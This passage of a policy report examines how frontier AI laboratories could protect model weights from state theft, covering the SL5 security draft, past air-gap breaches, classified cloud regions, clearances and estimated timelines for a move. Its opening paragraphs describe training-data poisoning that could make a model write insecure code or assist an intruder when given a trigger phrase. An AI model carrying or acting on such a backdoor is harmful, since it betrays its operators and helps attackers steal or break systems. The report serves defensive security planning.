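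Poisoned training data is another problem. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes research finding that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples whatever the size of the training set. A larger model is therefore not much harder to poison, but the few bad samples are harder to find among trillions of tokens. Since no known detector is reliable against a skilled attacker, Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to record which version of the detector screened each batch and rescan the batch when detection improves. Rescanning could reveal an attack, but perhaps only after the laboratory had finished training the model.

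Poisoned data could help an attacker steal weights indirectly, by making a model write insecure code or assist an intruder when given a particular phrase. This is a greater concern for laboratories that use models to write their security software than for an agency that uses a chatbot to summarize documents.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes avoiding many of these problems with a facility that only serves finished models. It would use one-way links, strict separation between its parts and mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly. RAND thinks companies could build such a facility to the SL5 standard today with proven technology, although it recommends detailed design and prototyping first. Users would have to accept fixed software, limited connections and very little physical access. This might suit an intelligence agency, but a laboratory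 could not develop its next model there.

Training under SL5 rules is further away. MATS, a research training program, says the team behind the SL5 draft is prototyping mock data centers with frontier laboratories. Nobody seems to have run a full training cluster under these rules yet, so their effect on security and the pace of research is still a matter of opinion.

### Air gaps that failed

Attackers have crossed air gaps before. In 2008, malicious software spread through American military networks, including classified ones, after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The Pentagon blamed a foreign intelligence service and temporarily banned flash drives. Cleaning up the networks took more than a year. The public still does not know how much secret data, if any, reached the attackers.

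Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It probably arrived on a removable drive or a contractor's computer. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which are the kind of attacker SL5 is supposed to stop. Because Stuxnet was sabotage, it didn't need to send anything back out. Someone stealing weights would have to cross the air gap in both directions or recruit an insider.

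Insiders have stolen data from classified networks without using malicious software. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a Secret network onto disks and gave them to WikiLeaks. Those text files were small, whereas a terabyte of weights would have filled more than a thousand CDs. But a thief today would use larger-capacity storage, so the size of the weights protects them much less from an insider than from a remote hacker.

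The SL5 rules would have made all of these attacks harder. Computers that run only signed programs should reject software from a stray flash drive, and an analyst who needs a second person's approval cannot copy files to a disk unnoticed. An ordinary classified region has some of these protections too, and the government tightened its rules after both American cases. These cases show that states can cross air gaps, but not how often such attacks succeed, because failed attacks rarely become public and some successful ones may remain undiscovered.

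### Copies on ordinary servers

A sealed region does not protect a model if the laboratory also keeps the same weights on ordinary servers, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has a 30% chance of stealing the weights from a laboratory's commercial data center and an independent 2% chance of stealing them from a classified region. Its overall chance is then 31.4%, and making the region completely secure would reduce that only to 30%. Adding a secure copy without removing a less secure one slightly increases the total risk.

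Ordinary copies of the weights have much weaker protection. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that found that neither existing data centers nor laboratories are secure enough to stop states from stealing weights. Laboratories could improve their security with the 262 controls in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which RAND considers feasible within six to 12 months. But SL3 is meant to stop organized criminals and disgruntled employees, so a leading state would still find these copies easier to steal than those in the region.

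The finished model and its backups are usually not the only copies. During training, the cluster regularly saves its progress in files called checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. FAI points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards do not protect checkpoints well enough. A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as good as the final version. A laboratory that trains outside the region and then moves the finished model in has to find and erase every checkpoint left outside, and even then it cannot know whether someone copied one earlier.

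Help Net Security reports that companies are also asking laboratories to run frontier models on customer-controlled infrastructure, including sovereign clouds. Every such agreement puts a copy of the weights in another place where the laboratory depends on someone else's security.

The SL5 draft avoids the problem by keeping training, research and internal use of a model inside the air-gapped network from the beginning. It bars public connections to that network, so a laboratory could not sell online access to its most valuable model, though it could still sell a weaker one from ordinary servers. Thiergart and colleagues expect this arrangement to become more attractive as laboratories gain more from using their best models for their own research than from selling access to them. Until then, a laboratory that follows the draft would give up much of the income from its best model, while competitors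 could keep selling theirs.

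## How quickly could a frontier laboratory move in?

A laboratory could probably have a copy of a finished model running in a classified region within months. Moving all its weights and researchers would take at least two years, and building a new accredited campus would take at least three. These estimates assume the government agrees to let the laboratory in. No laboratory appears to have publicly tested whether a company may use a classified region mainly to protect its own property.

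### Permission to enter

The company and its weights need separate permission. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, makes a company eligible only if its access meets a legitimate need of the American government or a foreign one. A laboratory's wish to protect its own product probably doesn't qualify, so the laboratory needs an agency that wants something from it, such as a working model or a joint research project.

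An executive order of June 2026 may give agencies a reason to sponsor laboratories. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that it asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The order itself, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also makes it federal policy to work with companies on protecting private computer systems. An agency could cite both aims to justify sponsorship, but neither requires the agency to provide space in a classified region.

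A model's weights don't have to be classified to enter a classified region, since classified computers hold plenty of unclassified files. Getting the weights out again is harder, because staff must check that anything leaving a classified network contains no secrets, and they can't do that by reading a terabyte of numbers. A digital fingerprint taken before entry could prove that a file hadn't changed, but it would no longer match a model that had been trained further inside. A laboratory that moved its only copy into a region might therefore be unable to sell the next version outside.

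The government could also try to classify the weights, which would give it a clear duty to protect them. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which appears to be still in force, sets four conditions:

- An official with the authority to classify information makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
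- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

Frontier weights could probably meet all of these conditions except the second. A contract could meet that one by giving the government control of the weights or by paying for the training. The decision could then be quick, because when a contractor sends an agency information that seems to need classification, the agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. But officials may not classify information to restrain competition, and they must leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt that it needs classification.

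The laboratory could not sell a classified model, and classification normally lasts ten years and can last 25, far longer than a model stays commercially useful. The order also extends classification to new material that restates or incorporates classified information. A smaller model trained on a classified model's answers might count as such material, in which case the laboratory could not sell it either.

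Congress could remove the ownership condition. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies sensitive nuclear research, as a precedent for AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so a law covering weights should be easier to defend in court than one covering research methods. To keep researchers from publishing their methods, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. These arguments concern hypothetical laws, and no court has ruled on the question.

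Until Congress acts, the practical route is to sell the government a service. A second possibility is AWS's Secret cloud for contractors, which Amazon limits to organizations in the government's industrial security program. Each customer needs DCSA's approval and a private connection from its own secure facility, so a laboratory would need an accredited facility before it could use the service. Amazon says customers can set up new classified environments there in days, but MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives* reports that the service itself followed a "multi-year collaboration" with DISA and DCSA.

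### Government sites

A laboratory could also move onto a site the government already runs. The Energy Department is the most obvious host, because it owns guarded laboratories with large computers and can approve its own systems. In June 2026 the department's National Nuclear Security Administration announced a cloud, built with AWS, for Secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026). It will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and production sites and host its first projects for the Genesis Mission, the department's program for using AI in science, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*.

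This would suit a copy of a model that helps weapons scientists, as o3 does at Los Alamos. It would suit a company's main research much less, because the host agency has its own work to do on the machines and its administrators could access the weights.

Building on federal land is a looser version of the same idea. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private companies to build AI data centers. A laboratory that built there would have a government landlord experienced in guarding nuclear material, but it would still have to construct the building, install the chips and find an official to accredit it.

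### Chips and power

The number of AI chips in the classified regions isn't public, and the best available figure is for a planned expansion. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI computing for the American government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions. It planned to start construction in 2026, but MeriTalk noted that it gave no locations or detailed schedule. In June 2026 AWS still described the 1.3 gigawatts as a goal.

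The table compares that expansion with what different kinds of hosting need. It assumes that each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and draws two kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and networking.

| System | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy of a one-trillion-parameter model | 8 | 16 kilowatts |
| Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos | 2,560 | Under 5 megawatts |
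| A training cluster the size of xAI's first one in Memphis (2024) | 100,000 | 200 megawatts |
| AWS's planned expansion, classified and unclassified | Up to 650,000 | 1,300 megawatts |

A single server can hold a copy of the model, and a few hundred chips could serve an agency with thousands of users. An existing region may well have that many to spare. Training needs far more capacity. Companies have outgrown clusters like xAI's first one and are building campuses that each draw more than a gigawatt. AWS's whole expansion is roughly the size of one such campus.

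The expansion will also be spread out. If AWS divided it equally among the three kinds of region, and then between its two Top Secret regions, each Top Secret region would gain about 217 megawatts. That would be enough for about 108,000 chips, or one training cluster by 2024 standards, if no agency used any of it. But agencies will use it, and a laboratory that wanted to train there would be competing for space with them, AWS's main customers. AWS is offering American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available until October 2030, to move their work into its cloud, according to Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026).

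### Research without the internet

Researchers who move behind an air gap lose web search and direct access to online software packages. Their code relies on hundreds of free packages that other people update constantly. The laboratory can keep checked copies of the common ones inside, but a researcher who needs a new package has to wait for staff to inspect it. If each inspection takes a day, an experiment that turns out to need three new packages, one after another, is delayed by three days.

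Some training also depends on the live internet, because laboratories teach models to browse websites and operate online software by letting them practice. Inside an air gap, the models would have to practice on saved copies, which go out of date and don't always react as the real sites do. Feedback from paying customers would arrive late, in batches. If a cluster developed an obscure fault, the chip maker's engineers would have to travel to the site because they couldn't log in remotely.

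Staff could not take their phones into the secure area or work from home. But Thiergart and colleagues would let an air-gapped network include remote offices, for instance in San Francisco, over encrypted links, so researchers would not all have to move near the data center. The laboratory would save on relocation but spend more on construction, because each office would have to meet the same security requirements as the data center.

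AI could make it easier for researchers to work in isolation. A laboratory's own models can run on the air-gapped network, where they could answer programming questions that researchers now look up online. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to run many of the experiments there as well, in confined environments. Rules such as leaving phones at the door wouldn't hinder automated researchers, but their work would still require software and data from outside.

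No one seems to have published a measurement of how much an air gap slows AI research. The size of the slowdown strongly affects how long a laboratory can keep its lead. If a laboratory were six months ahead of its nearest rival, the rival would catch up in 30 months if isolation slowed the laboratory by 20%, and in 12 months if it slowed the laboratory by 50%.

### Three cases

The following formula gives a rough estimate of how long a move would take:

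Time = admission + the longest of (space, chips, staff) + authorization + transfer

Admission means finding a sponsor, signing a contract and, where necessary, obtaining a security clearance for the company. The laboratory can then prepare the space, obtain chips and clear its staff at the same time, so this stage takes as long as the slowest of the three. Transfer includes moving the files, testing the system and erasing copies elsewhere.

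| Step, in months | Serving copy in an existing region | Whole laboratory in existing accredited space | New accredited campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 1–6 (assumed) | 3–18 (partly assumed) | 3–18 (partly assumed) |
| Space | 0 | 0–6 (assumed) | 24–48 (upper end assumed) |
| Chips | 0–12 (assumed) | 6–18 (assumed) | 6–18 (assumed) |
| Staff | 0–3 (assumed) | 12–18 (partly assumed) | 12–18 (partly assumed) |
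| Authorization | 1–6 (assumed) | 8–15 | 8–15 |
| Transfer | 0–1 (assumed) | 1–3 (assumed) | 1–3 (assumed) |
| **Total** | **2–25** | **24–54** | **36–84** |

The authorization figures for the two larger moves are based on Microsoft's experience. It waited about eight months for its Top Secret cloud to open and almost 15 months for unrestricted military use of its Secret cloud. The upper figure for admission in those moves adds the 40 weeks that a foreign-ownership review commonly takes to about nine months for finding a sponsor and agreeing on a contract. The lower figure assumes the company already has its facility clearance and a willing agency.

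Adding up the steps probably overstates the total time, because some steps can partly overlap, as when officials approve a building's plans during construction. A project is also unlikely to match the slowest figure at every step.

**A serving copy.** The timing depends mostly on whether the region has spare chips, because the cloud company already has the building and most of the cleared staff. With spare chips, the laboratory mainly waits for signatures; otherwise, chips have to be bought and installed in a sealed facility. The two best-documented examples, Los Alamos at about seven months and Microsoft at about 18, fall within the range. No publicly known deployment has been as fast as two months, which would be realistic only for a company with a contract and an approved system already in place.

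The admission range is based partly on a claim by CIA director John Ratcliffe. According to Infobae, he said the agency had cut its acquisition times from 12–24 months to less than six. An agency still working at the old pace would add six to 18 months to the slow estimate.

How quickly a whole laboratory could move into existing space depends on its staff, and citizenship is a bigger obstacle than the wait for clearances. In the earlier example, the laboratory needed 300 people inside, but only 180 of them could ever get clearances. The other 120 would have to stop working with the weights, or the laboratory would have to keep some weights outside for them and never complete the move.

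This estimate also assumes that enough accredited space exists. A few halls could hold the weights and some research machines, but no public source identifies an accredited hall with enough power for a frontier training cluster. A laboratory that could not find one would have to wait for somebody to build it.

Construction, including the connection to the power grid, determines how long **a new campus** takes. Estimates for ordinary SCIFs run as high as 24 months from planning to accreditation, and AWS took 27 months to open a European region that holds no classified data. The upper figure of 48 months for a new campus allows for a long wait for electricity, which a laboratory can do little to shorten.

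The laboratory could skip the admission step by accrediting the campus itself, as the SL5 draft allows. If its own security review took three to six months, the total would fall to between 28 and 57 months. The saving is modest in the fastest case because construction and obtaining electrical transformers take just as long whoever approves the site.

### Shortcuts

The next table applies possible shortcuts to the fastest estimate for each case, in months.

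| Shortcut | Serving copy | Whole laboratory in existing space | New campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 24 | 36 |
| Interim clearances | 2 | 18, at Secret only | 36 |
| Emergency orders | 1 | 14 | 26 |
| Building finished in advance | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| Building, chips, cleared staff and admission all ready in advance | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Interim clearances save time only when the laboratory is waiting for staff to be cleared. In a Secret region, they could bring in many of the citizens within three months, after which the wait for chips would determine the schedule. They don't give access to SCI, and they don't speed up a campus that is still under construction.

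Temporary accreditation works on a small scale. ExecutiveBiz's *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense* (2026) describes Menace-I, Anduril's transportable shelter for racks of AWS equipment. Two people without specialist training can set it up in under ten minutes, and ExecutiveBiz says it is accredited for SCI. With suitable chips, a shelter like this could run a copy of a frontier model for one agency. A training cluster would need well over a thousand racks, too many to house this way.

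A temporary authorization for a large system saves less time than it seems to. Microsoft waited almost eight months for a restricted 90-day approval of its Secret cloud, at least as long as the lower authorization time in the table of cases.

Emergency powers would speed up decisions more than physical work. A determined government could issue an authorization in days, though the speed wouldn't make the system any safer. The table assumes that emergency orders remove the wait for admission and reduce authorization to one month. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also require suppliers to fill defense orders before others, which might speed up delivery of chips and electrical equipment. The estimate for a new campus would still be over two years.

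The American government has shown that it can restrict AI models within days. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Washington issued an export-control directive three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model. That directive limited access, whereas an order to protect a model's weights would require somewhere secure to store them.

Building in advance saves the most time for a new campus. A developer could put up the walls, power supply and shielding to ICD 705 standards and leave the halls empty until a laboratory needed them. The campus would then take 24 months instead of 36, limited by the wait for cleared staff rather than by construction. To take much less than 24 months, the laboratory would also have to clear its people and buy its chips beforehand. Even then, authorization would take eight months and transfer one.

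Keeping an accredited shell empty would be expensive, and an agency would have to keep sponsoring it. The laboratory could run ordinary work there first and seal the building later. But by then uncleared technicians would have had access for years, and one of them could have hidden a device in a wall or a server. Inspectors would have to search the site before anyone trusted it with model weights, and they might miss something.

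AWS's government expansion may be the closest thing to an already funded shell. If construction starts in 2026 and takes as long as it did for the campus in the table, the new halls would open between 2028 and 2030. Laboratories could benefit only if the government let them rent some of the space for their own work.

### Published estimates

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the SL5 draft, started in March 2025 and wants AI infrastructure to be able to withstand leading states by 2028 or 2029. That allows about three to five years, in line with the faster half of the estimates for a new campus. The group's target of activating SL5 within six months is compatible with those estimates only if laboratories do nearly everything beforehand, including most of the security review. Thiergart and colleagues likewise give priority to construction, hardware and staff training, which a laboratory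 can't add at short notice.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but it now thinks SL5 is feasible for a center that only serves finished models. The distinction between serving and research also separates the first case from the other two. RAND did not say, however, that such a center could open within months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an expert panel, says secure facilities and supply chains will likely take years. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list protecting weights from theft among the tasks that countries must begin early. Thiergart is also a lead author of the SL5 draft, so that draft and the 2024 paper should not count as independent support.

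None of these sources tested its forecast on a real laboratory. They agree that the full job takes years, but they give few figures for individual steps, so they can't show whether staff, chips or buildings would cause the longest delay.

### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

One argument for moving quickly is that a laboratory can't get stolen weights back, and every month a valuable model spends on ordinary servers gives a foreign state another chance to take them. Governments can also shorten the move, because much of the estimated delay is waiting rather than work. An AWS official told ExecutiveBiz that the company's partners had cut the time AI companies need to prepare for classified compliance from over a year to a few months. AWS sells this help, and preparation is only part of the process, but the claim is consistent with how quickly some models have reached classified networks.

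Construction can also be faster than the table assumes. In 2024 xAI put 100,000 chips into operation in Memphis in about four months by converting an old factory. It did not have to build a SCIF, clear its workers or screen every component, so the project is little evidence of how fast a company could secure a cluster. A laboratory that found a suitable building with power could still beat the lower figure of 24 months.

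The strongest reason to wait is that chips with the right security features don't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that these features take chip makers years to develop and that laboratories must request them during chip design. A laboratory that filled a new campus in 2027 might have to replace its chips a few years later to reach SL5. It could reduce this risk by building the shell before buying the chips.

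The security rules are also changing. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-12, a memorandum that created a new framework for securing systems that hold classified information and rescinded earlier directives, according to Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). A laboratory that designed its network to the old rules might have to revise it. But governments revise security rules regularly, so a laboratory that waited for the rules to stop changing might never start.

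A rushed move could also leave the laboratory worse off. Officials who approve the new system without reading the evidence create false confidence in its security, and researchers who find it unbearable will look for ways around it. Rivals who stayed on ordinary servers would keep working at full speed.

RUSI objects that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving quietly out of open politics and into national security. Putting laboratories' research inside classified regions would extend that shift, since outside scientists, journalists and most congressional staff could no longer see the work. A privately accredited campus would avoid some of this, because the government would not control who entered.

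AI companies' own forecasts leave little time for a move. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Both companies have commercial reasons to sound confident. A laboratory that began at the end of 2026 would finish moving into existing space at the end of 2028 at the earliest, and into a new campus at the end of 2029. If the forecasts are roughly right, the models most worth stealing could exist before either move was complete.

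A laboratory that waits for such a model before starting construction would therefore leave the model exposed for years. The laboratory can begin the slowest steps now without deciding whether to seal off its research. It can apply for a facility clearance, reserve land and power, and tell chip makers what it needs. If AI progress slows, the laboratory will have spent some money early, but it could still use the site as an ordinary data center.
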